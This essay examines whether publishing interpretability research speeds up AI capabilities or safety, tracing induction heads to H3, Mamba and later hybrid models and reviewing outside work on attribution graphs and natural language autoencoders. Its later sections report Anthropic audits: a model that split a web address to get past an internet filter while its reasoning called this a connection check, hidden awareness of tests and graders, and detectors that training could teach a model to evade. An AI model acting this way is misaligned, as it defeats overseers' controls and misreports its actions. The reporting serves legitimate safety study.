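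Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing who could read it. If publishing a project would do direct harm, he thought it was probably better to have worked on something else. He wanted a large, thriving field that valued scientific understanding, and feared one where people gained status by making models stronger. He accepted that researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without giving them any better understanding of their models. But he thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people, and that newcomers already worried far too much.

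This is good advice for choosing a project, but it doesn't remove the need for review. People often start a harmless project and find something they weren't looking for, and by then it is too late to choose different research.

Nanda has since put less weight on avoiding work that helps capabilities. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said safety work that doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work, because safety work aims to make models do what people want, and customers will pay for that. He would ask whether the work advances safety more than capabilities, and thought work that advances both a lot might be excellent. He answered the objection that companies would do such work anyway by saying they would do it in a hurry, usually by adding more training data showing the right behaviour. He expected that approach to fail against deception.

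His test gives the same answers as the subtraction in the example above, so it needs the same forecasts. His team has changed what it works on, as Nanda explained in December 2025, but it did so to get results it could check on current models, not because its earlier work had seemed too dangerous.

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, thought that work too risky to publish was often not worth doing, because people might misuse or copy it. He wanted any risky work to be done by people who didn't stand to profit from it, which would rule out anyone who owns shares in the AI company they work for. He also pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable made them perform worse, and he took this as another reason to publish those methods. He doubted that interpretability deserved special suspicion when RLHF was already changing the world.

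The most worried contributor was Lucius, presumably Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who later worked at Apollo Research, the safety organisation Hobbhahn directed. Lucius thought the field had done little for capabilities only because it had barely begun to understand networks. In Lucius's view, detecting deception properly would probably require understanding networks well enough to hand-code a language model about as good as GPT-2, without training it. Lucius expected that much insight to bring a high risk of massive capability gains, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Hobbhahn and Chan also asked Soares, who favoured the closed network he described in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*.

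By Lucius's own standard, the field is still far from the danger point. In July 2026 Bushnaq and co-authors published *Challenge: Hand coding weights for efficient sequence memorisation*, an attempt to write the weights of a tiny network by hand so that it would memorise random labels for pairs of inputs. With 90% accuracy required, their network stored about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same size. They invited the public to do better. But an AI developer can use an interpretability result without understanding the whole model, so this standard may not warn of danger in time.

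Another recent work by Bushnaq, *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026), shows how hard it can be to sort a result into safety or capabilities. It used a method that splits a model's weights into many simple parts, and an AI labelled each part according to the text that activated it. Bushnaq picked the only part whose label mentioned German and no other language, and trained a single number that scaled that part up or down. Training on about four word fragments of German text was enough to wreck the small model's German while leaving its English nearly intact. A standard fine-tuning method needed 32 and also damaged French and Spanish, which the single-number edit largely spared. Both methods harmed Italian.

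Bushnaq called the comparison cheating in a sense, because splitting up the weights had already used plenty of German text. Still, this kind of control could help a safety team remove a dangerous ability, and could also help a product team get the behaviour it wants in fewer attempts. The code for splitting the weights is public.

Bushnaq may still be worried despite publishing it. When someone proposed making models more useful for careful research, Bushnaq asked in an undated comment why people wouldn't use them just as much to speed up capabilities. But Bushnaq, Casper and Nanda, who had disagreed about secrecy, all contributed to the public research agenda by Sharkey and colleagues, which lists better training and faster models among the field's possible uses.

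### What a reviewer can and cannot know

A reviewer can tell from the paper itself whether it proposes a change to how people build or train networks or only describes what one trained model does, and whether it comes with code that runs on popular open models. If the reviewer suspects that an idea would improve a model, someone can often try it on a small one. Conjecture suggested this approach for unclear cases, with staff starting a secret side project to find out how dangerous an idea was before discussing it openly. The test isn't conclusive, because some ideas help small models but not large ones, or the reverse.

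The reviewer can't know what other people will do with the result. MIRI wrote in 2018 that it seemed "very difficult to predict in advance which other ideas a given insight may unlock". Hobbhahn and Chan conceded that it was often hard to predict whether a paper would help capabilities more than alignment. One commenter on their proposal expected that people would often learn which only years after publication. The commenter thought that making AI strong and making it safe required much the same knowledge, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

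MIRI was writing about deep theory, and its warning is too pessimistic for most interpretability papers. A reviewer can be fairly confident that a study of how one model closes quotation marks won't transform AI. Foundational insights are harder to judge, and Hobbhahn and Chan themselves consider them the riskiest. Review is therefore likely to be most accurate on papers where a mistake would do little harm.

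Experts disagree about the effects of interpretability papers that have been public for years. In the discussion of the proposal, Nanda argued that work like Anthropic's early papers on transformer circuits could have a huge benefit by drawing many researchers into useful interpretability research. Another researcher replied that the work was great but had still been "pretty harmful to publish", because it also inspired people trying to build better architectures. Two other commenters discussed a bet on whether machine-learning engineers would put any of Olah's interpretability articles among the ten most useful things to read, but couldn't agree on the odds. A reviewer will probably find it even harder to judge a paper's effects before it is published.

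A commenter who favoured publishing proposed a simpler rule, to withhold a result only if there is a specific reason to think it dangerous. Physicists kept some nuclear results secret for such reasons, but acting on a vague worry that physics might lead to a bomb would have stopped nearly all publication. The rule would prevent a lot of needless secrecy, but it would also let through any result whose danger nobody has thought of yet. The commenter was unsure how to treat a tool that could explain an entire network, but didn't consider the case central because such a tool would have nearly solved interpretability. In a field where a few results have most of the impact, though, a few such cases could determine whether the policy does good or harm overall.

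Reviewers will also find it hard to learn from experience. Anthropic's interpretability page listed 35 results. If 5% of results were dangerous, as in the invented example, a random set of that size would contain fewer than two dangerous ones on average. That is too few to show whether the reviewers judged well, even if every company that benefited admitted it.

A reviewer who looks only for help to capabilities can miss another danger that Hobbhahn and Chan described. If researchers publish a good deception detector, a developer can train a model until the detector stops going off. The model may then have learned only to avoid that detector, and safety researchers will have lost an independent check. So publishing a probe could still be risky, even though Hobbhahn and Chan ranked probes as fairly low-risk because they rarely change how people build networks.

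In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Nanda defended research on training models with interpretability tools, which some safety researchers consider forbidden. He worried more about detectors that developers keep updating during training than about fixed ones, because the model might gradually become hard for any similar detector to read. He didn't know whether this intuition was right, and argued that researchers should run experiments to find out. Until they do, reviewers have little evidence for judging how serious the risk is when a paper describes a new detector.

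Hobbhahn faced this uncertainty at his own organisation. A few months after the proposal, Apollo Research (2023) adopted "differential publishing", which classed projects as public, private or secret. Every new project started as secret. The director, then Hobbhahn, normally chose the level after consulting the person who had proposed the project, and Apollo planned to widen access in small steps where it could. It also promised to actively try to publish everything it judged safe. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes much the same policy, with projects starting at the highest level of privacy.

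Apollo therefore starts from the same default as MIRI when deciding case by case, but it makes a stronger promise to release what it can. This is sensible because Apollo studies dangerous abilities and handles other companies' secrets. Neither document reports how many projects stayed secret or how many decisions Apollo came to regret, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers are closer to the good reviewers in the example or to the coin toss.

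## Whether published interpretability has made AI more capable

Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads influenced H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the standard design for language models. Developers in the United States and China have since released very large models that use later designs of a similar kind. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in these designs would have happened without Anthropic's paper.

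### What Anthropic found

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, which gives each token (a word or word fragment) information about the token before it. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry", the induction head uses this information to find "Potter".

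The team thought induction heads, a simple mechanism, might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error on the 50th token and on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4, at the same time as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model is in effect choosing among a third fewer options at the 500th token than at the 50th. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

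Later work extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial sequences when the researchers disabled their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse with its induction heads disabled than with them intact, but stayed above chance.

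Olsson and colleagues also changed the design of the transformer, the standard attention-based network, to test their explanation. Attention finds a token by its key, a list of numbers describing that token. In each head, they blended a token's key with the key of the token before it, *k*ⱼ′ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁, with *s* learned during training. This made the first of the two heads unnecessary. Models with a single layer, which normally can't form induction heads, then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The paper gave readers a working change to the transformer, although its purpose was scientific.

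### From a finding to a design test

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text and updating it with each token. In 2022 they needed less computation on long texts but were clearly worse at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small tests. In the induction test, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the recall test, it might read "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and have to answer "2". They took the recall test from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, not from interpretability research. But Anthropic gave a reason to take such tests seriously by arguing that the ability to solve them accounted for most in-context learning.

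Two existing state-space designs did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they couldn't reliably remember what had followed a particular token or compare tokens in different places. They built H3 to do both. It computes three lists, *Q*, *K* and *V*, from the input and combines them as *Q* ⊙ *D*(*S*(*K*) ⊙ *V*), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, *S* is a short memory of recent tokens and *D* is a long one. When H3 processes the "2" in the example, *S* still holds the "a" from one step earlier, so the first multiplication stores the "2" in long-term memory. When "a" appears again, multiplying by *Q* retrieves the "2".

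The tests used two-layer models. The team then trained 12-layer models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web text and compared their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
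| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

On its own, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points and nearly matched the transformer, which suggests that the tests had revealed a real weakness. But the best result came from a hybrid that kept two attention layers, and there H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2. Gated State Spaces had failed the induction test almost completely, yet with two attention layers it also beat the transformer, presumably because attention can handle the recall that the other layers are bad at. So at this size, most of the hybrid's gain over the transformer didn't depend on the tests.

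Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text about 1.5 times as fast as a similar transformer after a prompt of 512 tokens, and 2.4 times as fast after 1,536. The team also wrote software to train state-space models faster, but this software drew more on knowledge of graphics chips than on interpretability.

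### Hyena

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) introduced harder versions of the tests, describing them as "grounded in" mechanistic interpretability. Its architecture, Hyena, generalises H3. It alternates multiplication with long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the earlier inputs. A small network generates the weights. The computation needed for a text of length *L* grows roughly as *L* log *L* instead of *L*².

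Poli and colleagues used the recall test to choose between ways of producing the weights. With texts of 131,000 tokens and 30 possible symbols, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The tests also seemed informative about real language, because they ranked designs in the same order as perplexity on the Pile did. A designer who can reject a bad idea with a two-layer model doesn't need a full training run to do it, which is the faster-iteration route that Hobbhahn and Chan described.

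The gains on ordinary text were modest. At 355 million weights, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer, with about 18% less computing (the paper rounds this to 20%). At the smaller size tested, the reduction was under 1%. Hyena overtook FlashAttention, a highly optimised version of attention, only at lengths somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. It was twice as fast at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

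### The argument in 2023

Some AI safety researchers saw H3 as the first concrete example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. The researcher who raised it on a safety forum didn't expect either paper to bring powerful AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. But H3 showed that understanding models could help people build better ones, so the researcher took the risks of publishing more seriously.

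Chan disagreed that H3 should change anyone's mind much. Chan said authors had credited interpretability for ideas before, but as far as Chan knew, none of those ideas had contributed to the best models or survived at larger scale. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks eventually lose out to simpler designs with more computing power. Chan named some exceptions, including layer normalisation and the skip connections that carry information past a layer, but didn't attribute them to interpretability. Chan conceded that if few advances last, each failure is only weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

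Another researcher went further, saying interpretability had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", and challenged critics to name one major advance it had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, provided the results in its paper held up.

In 2023, Hyena was weak evidence that published interpretability had made AI more capable. Its language models had well under a billion weights, and an 18% saving on a small model often disappears on a large one. By the end of that year, critics could have cited a better example.

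### From H3 to Mamba

The main idea in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) is selection, in which each token determines how much the model remembers and forgets. Gu and Dao say they based this idea on intuition from small tests, including the induction test. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena, and *Mamba* puts selection in a simplified version of the H3 block.

Mamba was a much bigger advance than its predecessors had been. After training on 300 billion tokens, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests. Pythia, a family of open transformers trained on the same data, scored 59.1% at that size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion weights. Mamba also generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. When Gu and Dao trained it for the induction test on sequences of 256 tokens, it still answered perfectly on sequences of a million tokens. No other design they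 tried worked beyond twice its training length.

But Gu and Dao found part of the reasoning behind H3 insufficient. The H3 and Hyena papers had argued that multiplying signals together lets a model respond to the content of a text. Gu and Dao objected that such multiplication acts at one position at a time. In another of their tests, a model must copy certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A basic state-space model scored 18.3%. Putting it in an H3 block raised the score to 57.0%, while adding selection without the block raised it to 97.0%.

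Gu and Dao also showed that selection, in its simplest form, is a kind of gate that recurrent neural networks had used for years. In this form, Mamba's memory follows the rule *h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the new input and *g*ₜ, between 0 and 1, depends on that input. If *g*ₜ is near 0, the model ignores the input, and if it is near 1, the input replaces what was in memory. The induction test may have helped Gu and Dao see that state-space models needed such gates, but researchers already knew how to build them.

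### The models that developers shipped

NVIDIA used Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, in a series of hybrid models in 2025. The model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) builds on two of them, Nemotron-H and Nemotron 2 Nano. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that attention layers search a store that grows as the model writes, whereas a Mamba-2 layer needs only a constant amount of memory. The family therefore reads text mostly with Mamba-2 layers, plus a few attention layers.

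NVIDIA released the largest model in the family, with 550 billion weights, in June 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model matches leading Chinese open models in accuracy while generating text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5, for prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 64,000. The Mamba-2 layers account for only part of the speed difference, because the models also differ in size and NVIDIA ran its own on different software from the others.

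Chinese developers have mostly used another branch of the family, which includes Gated DeltaNet. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet as based on Mamba-2. For each new token, a Gated DeltaNet layer looks up the value its memory holds under that token's key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the design, presents it as better than Mamba-2 at learning which value belongs to which key, the skill that the recall test measures. But the update rule dates back to Widrow and Hoff's work in 1960, and researchers had applied it to language models by 2021, before Anthropic's induction-heads paper.

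Alibaba's Qwen models use Gated DeltaNet, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) contains one of the best public measurements of what it adds. The team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.87% over nine tests. The version with Gated DeltaNet in three out of four layers averaged 53.81% and did better on eight of the nine. The third version replaced Gated DeltaNet in those layers with ordinary attention restricted to the last 128 tokens, and averaged 51.15%. About a third of the improvement therefore came without Gated DeltaNet.

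Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as finer-grained because it can forget different parts of its memory at different rates. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use it, and that the model, with 2.8 trillion weights, was the largest open-weight release when it came out in July 2026. Other developers have also adopted Kimi Delta Attention. In tests for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), replacing Gated DeltaNet with it raised mathematics scores by 2–6 percentage points in models with 5 to 15 billion weights.

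The researcher who raised H3 in 2023 was therefore too pessimistic about this type of architecture, which open models now use at the largest scale. Chan was too, if these designs count as descending from interpretability research. But the speed advantage still depends on length. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier findings that it begins at about 8,000 tokens, close to where Hyena overtook FlashAttention.

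There is also some evidence that the advantage in quality shrinks as models grow. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention in small models of increasing width. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was 2.79 points better than attention's in the narrowest model but 0.10 worse in the widest. Qwen's much larger model still benefited, so the trend may not hold for hybrids, but the result is a reason not to extrapolate from small tests.

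### Who deserves the credit

The H3, Hyena and Mamba papers all say that tests linked to interpretability guided the design. This is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, which proves only that the earlier work was known, and it makes interpretability a real inspiration for all three. It is much less clear whether interpretability produced gains that would not have happened otherwise.

Several facts suggest that the field would have reached similar designs anyway. The recall test, the gates and the update rule in Gated DeltaNet all came from other research. State-space models had been improving since 2020, and Gated State Spaces with two attention layers did almost as well as H3. The large models released in 2025 and 2026 also keep some attention, so this comparison may be the best guide to what they gained from the tests. However, it comes from small models, and the difference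 between the two designs could matter more on long texts, where developers want as little attention as possible.

Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers still resemble Anthropic's work in one technical respect. Before storing anything, they pass each token's key through a short convolution, which mixes it with the keys just before it. Anthropic's altered transformer did the simplest version of this, and *S* in H3 does something similar. But Gu and Dao call H3's version a standard local convolution, so Qwen's engineers could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

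Even if interpretability caused these designs, it may only have made them arrive sooner. If another team would have found selection six months after Gu and Dao did, the externality is six months' use of it, not the whole value of Mamba. A commenter in the 2023 debate argued that when there are many ways to achieve something, one more may not help at all. That seems to describe capabilities research better than alignment, since thousands of people are trying to make models faster and any of several designs would work.

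I think published interpretability research inspired the three designs and probably sped up their development, but nobody has the evidence to say by how much.

### Other candidates

In 2019 Olah's best candidate for interpretability research that had made AI more capable was the work on checkerboard artifacts. Some networks enlarge a picture by adding copies of a learned filter at regular steps. If the filter is three pixels wide and the steps are two pixels, neighbouring copies overlap, so some pixels receive more contributions than others. This tends to leave a faint grid. Engineers can avoid it by enlarging the picture first and then applying an ordinary filter that covers every pixel equally.

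This fix is easier to credit to interpretability than H3 is, because the explanation leads directly to the remedy. But the explanation comes from the arithmetic of the design, and people can work it out without reverse-engineering a trained network. In Byrnes's terms, it is knowledge of why a design works.

Researchers have since tried to use interpretability in training. Bushnaq's German edit and Google DeepMind's use of sparse autoencoders to clean its detectors' training data both gave researchers useful control, but neither made a model generally more capable.

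Ordinary work on data has produced much larger measured effects. When NVIDIA added synthetic questions and answers during the last 100 billion tokens of a training experiment, the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8% to 41.9%. NVIDIA wrote the questions in the style of existing tests and filtered them by format, duplication and task. It didn't report using interpretability to choose them.

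### What a leaked idea is worth

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. If so, developers depend more on good ideas, which are much easier to copy than chips. This seems to make any leak of ideas from interpretability research more serious.

Most of those ideas come from outside interpretability, though. The Qwen Team reports that its 2026 model used about a ninth of the training computing of a larger predecessor, beat it on eight of 14 tests, and came within 2.6 points on the others. Besides Gated DeltaNet, the team credits four changes with no obvious origin in interpretability: a wider path for passing information between layers, a large table of common word sequences, a different training algorithm and better-chosen settings.

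Fast progress also makes each idea go out of date sooner. Suppose a paper lets a developer save 18% of its training computing, as Hyena did at its larger size. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, that saving gives the developer a lead of a little over three months. If they cut it to a quarter every year, the lead is less than two months. An interpretability result that cut the computing needed tenfold would still be very valuable, but the published examples save far less.

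### Olah's prediction and the claim of zero

Olah expected interpretability to benefit safety before it sped up capabilities. The capabilities half of this prediction has held up fairly well. Seven years later, the best-documented case of interpretability speeding up capabilities is a set of tests that helped several teams find a less compute-intensive substitute for attention, probably somewhat earlier than they would have otherwise. Still, H3 appeared only three years after the prediction, and it showed interpretability guiding the design of new models. By Olah's own standard, that was a reason to be a bit more cautious, though hardly to stop publishing.

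The claim that externalities are near zero was defensible in early 2023 but is now too strong. Mamba's designers used the induction test, and descendants of Mamba make up most of the layers in some of the largest open models. "Small" would be more accurate than "near zero", subject to Chan's qualification about rare successes.

The public record may also make the effect look smaller than it is. NVIDIA, Alibaba and Moonshot release their models' weights, so outsiders can see which designs they use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the largest interpretability teams and the best opportunity to use what those teams find, but they reveal far less about how they build their best models.

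## Whether publishing has sped up safety research

The labs say they publish interpretability research partly because outsiders will improve it and speed it up. Outsiders use the released tools and have found faults in them. It is much less clear that their work has made any commercial model safer.

### What outsiders did with the tools

Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracer code draws attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model contribute to a particular output. Other researchers soon built on it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group the features in a graph so that people spend less time labelling them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to the safety problem of models whose written reasoning (chain of thought) doesn't match what they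 are computing.

The best-documented case comes from Meta and the University of Edinburgh. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mistake in reasoning leaves a trace inside a model. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, solve problems step by step, and labelled each step right or wrong. They trained transcoders for the model and used the published code to draw a graph for each step. They then trained a classifier to spot wrong steps from the graph's shape, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

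They compared the classifier with ten other methods. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a method scores a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gets 50%. False alarms are the share of correct steps that a method flags when set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | Ranking accuracy, best other method | Ranking accuracy, graphs | False alarms, best other method | False alarms, graphs |
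|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 63.3% | 37.1% |
| School maths problems in words | 62.6% | 70.2% | 86.3% | 79.6% |

The graphs did best on every task, and in exploratory tests the team corrected faulty reasoning by adjusting individual features. But catching nearly all the errors in the word problems would also mean rechecking four out of five correct steps, and the signs of error differed from task to task. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computing to be a practical checker, and present it as a scientific instrument. The work is an advance that used published code, but a tool for correcting a model's reasoning is at least as useful for making the model more capable as for making it safer.

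The quickest outside response has been to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), paired models that turn activations into words and back. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, with versions for several open models. By October, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had cited a serious problem that a researcher named Anurin found in them. The open versions mostly summarise the text that the model has just read, and rely heavily on invented quotations from it. Anurin also gave explanations written for one model to another model's reconstructor, which turns words back into activations. The explanations still worked, though reconstruction worsened by an amount equivalent to undoing roughly 20–60% of the improvement from the last stage of training. An explanation that works for a different model is probably more about the text than about what the original model was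 doing with it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training goal allows this because it rewards an explanation for containing enough information to recover the activation, which a false description can do. For instance, if the first model always mentioned the same invented king when the text was about Korean history, the second could learn that the name stands for Korean history.

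Anthropic had looked for such codes before releasing the method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French made the recovered activations only slightly worse. Deleting true claims also hurt recovery more, on average, than deleting false ones. So the explanations seem to work mainly through their ordinary meaning. But these checks covered claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Safety auditors care about claims about what the model was thinking, and nobody has a similar way to check those.

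Other researchers have extended the method. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to compare a fine-tuned model with the original. The method recovered the secret word from most of the test models trained to conceal one. It did worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.

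The most thorough improvement came from people only partly outside Anthropic. Marco Bazzani was in its fellowship programme and Dan Mossing works there. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They let the tool read 28 layers at once instead of one, gave it information from earlier in the text, and briefly rewarded it for true claims. The new version beat the old one on most of their tests.

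Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training could make the tool worse for auditing. Every test score rose sharply over the first 100 training steps, but some then fell, even as the tool kept getting better at recovering activations. Neither longer training nor the new design helped on the test of whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several interpretability methods, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

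Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has had similar scrutiny. AI systems write the labels that say what each feature responds to, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether those labels still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. The researchers studied every layer of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3, using 16,384 features per layer, and repeated the main analyses on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama. They found that feature activity on a text's last token separated the test conditions cleanly from their baselines, whereas average activity over the whole text did not. A university group could hardly have done this if it had first needed to train its own tools for three sizes of Gemma.

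Within six months of the NLA paper, outsiders had found a flaw that affects how everyone should read the tool's output. This is good evidence that outsiders make the work better. Whether they also make it faster depends on what would have happened without publication. A private team might have taken much longer to find the flaw. But a researcher named Chalnev independently invented a very similar method at about the same time, so outsiders might have had something like it anyway, though probably without tests on a frontier model. For the same reason, Anthropic would have protected little by keeping the idea secret.

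What these people would otherwise have done also matters. In the 2023 discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, one academic said that colleagues were already publishing many machine-learning papers and would keep publishing regardless. The academic expected that if they switched to interpretability, they would gradually move towards work that helped both safety and capabilities, and still considered that progress. The study from Meta and Edinburgh is a good example of such work.

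### Whether the benefit reaches deployed models

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of using interpretability on a model before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the user mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne." The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had inferred that the user wasn't really an English speaker. That led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

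In this case, researchers used interpretability to trace a strange behaviour to its cause. But Anthropic did this before it published the method, so Claude's users would have benefited even if the company had kept the method secret.

The same tool gave Anthropic a new way to estimate how often its models recognise safety tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if the tool's explanation for any of them mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

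A response counts as aware if any of 50 explanations mentions a test, so false alarms are likely. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test for one token in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests its errors are rarer than that, at least on everyday text. The researchers also made the test questions more realistic, and measured awareness stayed the same or fell in all 11 evaluations. They treat the figures as useful for comparing evaluations, and don't claim to know how often the model really believes it is being tested.

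In a version of the auditing game, AI agents with the new tool found a model's hidden motive 12–15% of the time without seeing its training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed in most attempts. The researchers also had help from earlier work, which had located the relevant feature in the layer they trained the tool on. A version trained on a later layer missed the motive. Bazzani and Mossing's version, which reads many layers at once, could make choosing the right layer less important, though they tested it on a different model.

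By June 2026, interpretability had become a routine part of Anthropic's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, describes probes for dishonesty, cheating and other concerns that ran on every transcript during most of the later training. An AI investigator then examined the worst cases with an NLA. In one case, the model had been told not to access the internet directly, but it split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. Its written reasoning described this as checking the connection, while the NLA's output described a trick to bypass the filter.

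The investigation also found that the model often seemed to be thinking about how its training exercises would be graded, almost always without mentioning it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning flagged far fewer cases. When researchers suppressed the patterns linked to grading, the model did less of what its graders seemed to reward, such as announcing that it had followed instructions. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems it found with its probes, but did not change training in direct response to the concern about graders.

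Interpretability therefore changed several findings and some of the training. It is harder to show that interpretability changed a release decision. Anthropic's account of these internal analyses doesn't say that they delayed or stopped a release. Later in 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes this to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

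These audits used methods from both inside and outside Anthropic. The company developed the NLA, but built on earlier work by other researchers who had trained models to answer questions about activations. To check its findings about grading, Anthropic used a well-known technique from the open literature, comparing activations on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a grader. Its sparse autoencoders failed to measure awareness of grading, much as Google DeepMind's had performed disappointingly on harmful prompts. The open literature has therefore helped make deployed models easier to audit, but this is stronger evidence for the value of reading other people's papers than for the value of publishing one's own. Anthropic gains from publishing its own work only if outsiders' corrections reach the company, as Bazzani and Mossing's did.

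### What the company gets out of it

Publishing also benefits Anthropic in ways that have little to do with safety. Amodei's essay urges academics to take up interpretability, and the same paragraph ends by advertising jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. The fellowship programme shows how well such recruiting can work. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original version of the NLA as a fellow and is now one of the Anthropic paper's three lead authors. Anthropic gained a researcher and a valuable method, and a safety team gained a better tool.

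Anthropic also benefits from research that others fund. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduces software for training cross-layer transcoders, a design that came from Anthropic. Its funders include the German and Canadian governments and several philanthropic organisations.

Publishing can help with regulators too. The disclosure law that Amodei wanted would be less of a burden for a company that already publishes a lot than for a more secretive rival. He thought it was too early to require particular interpretability tests, which is reasonable because nobody knew what a good test would be. Amodei was also open about the commercial motive and taunted competitors with it.

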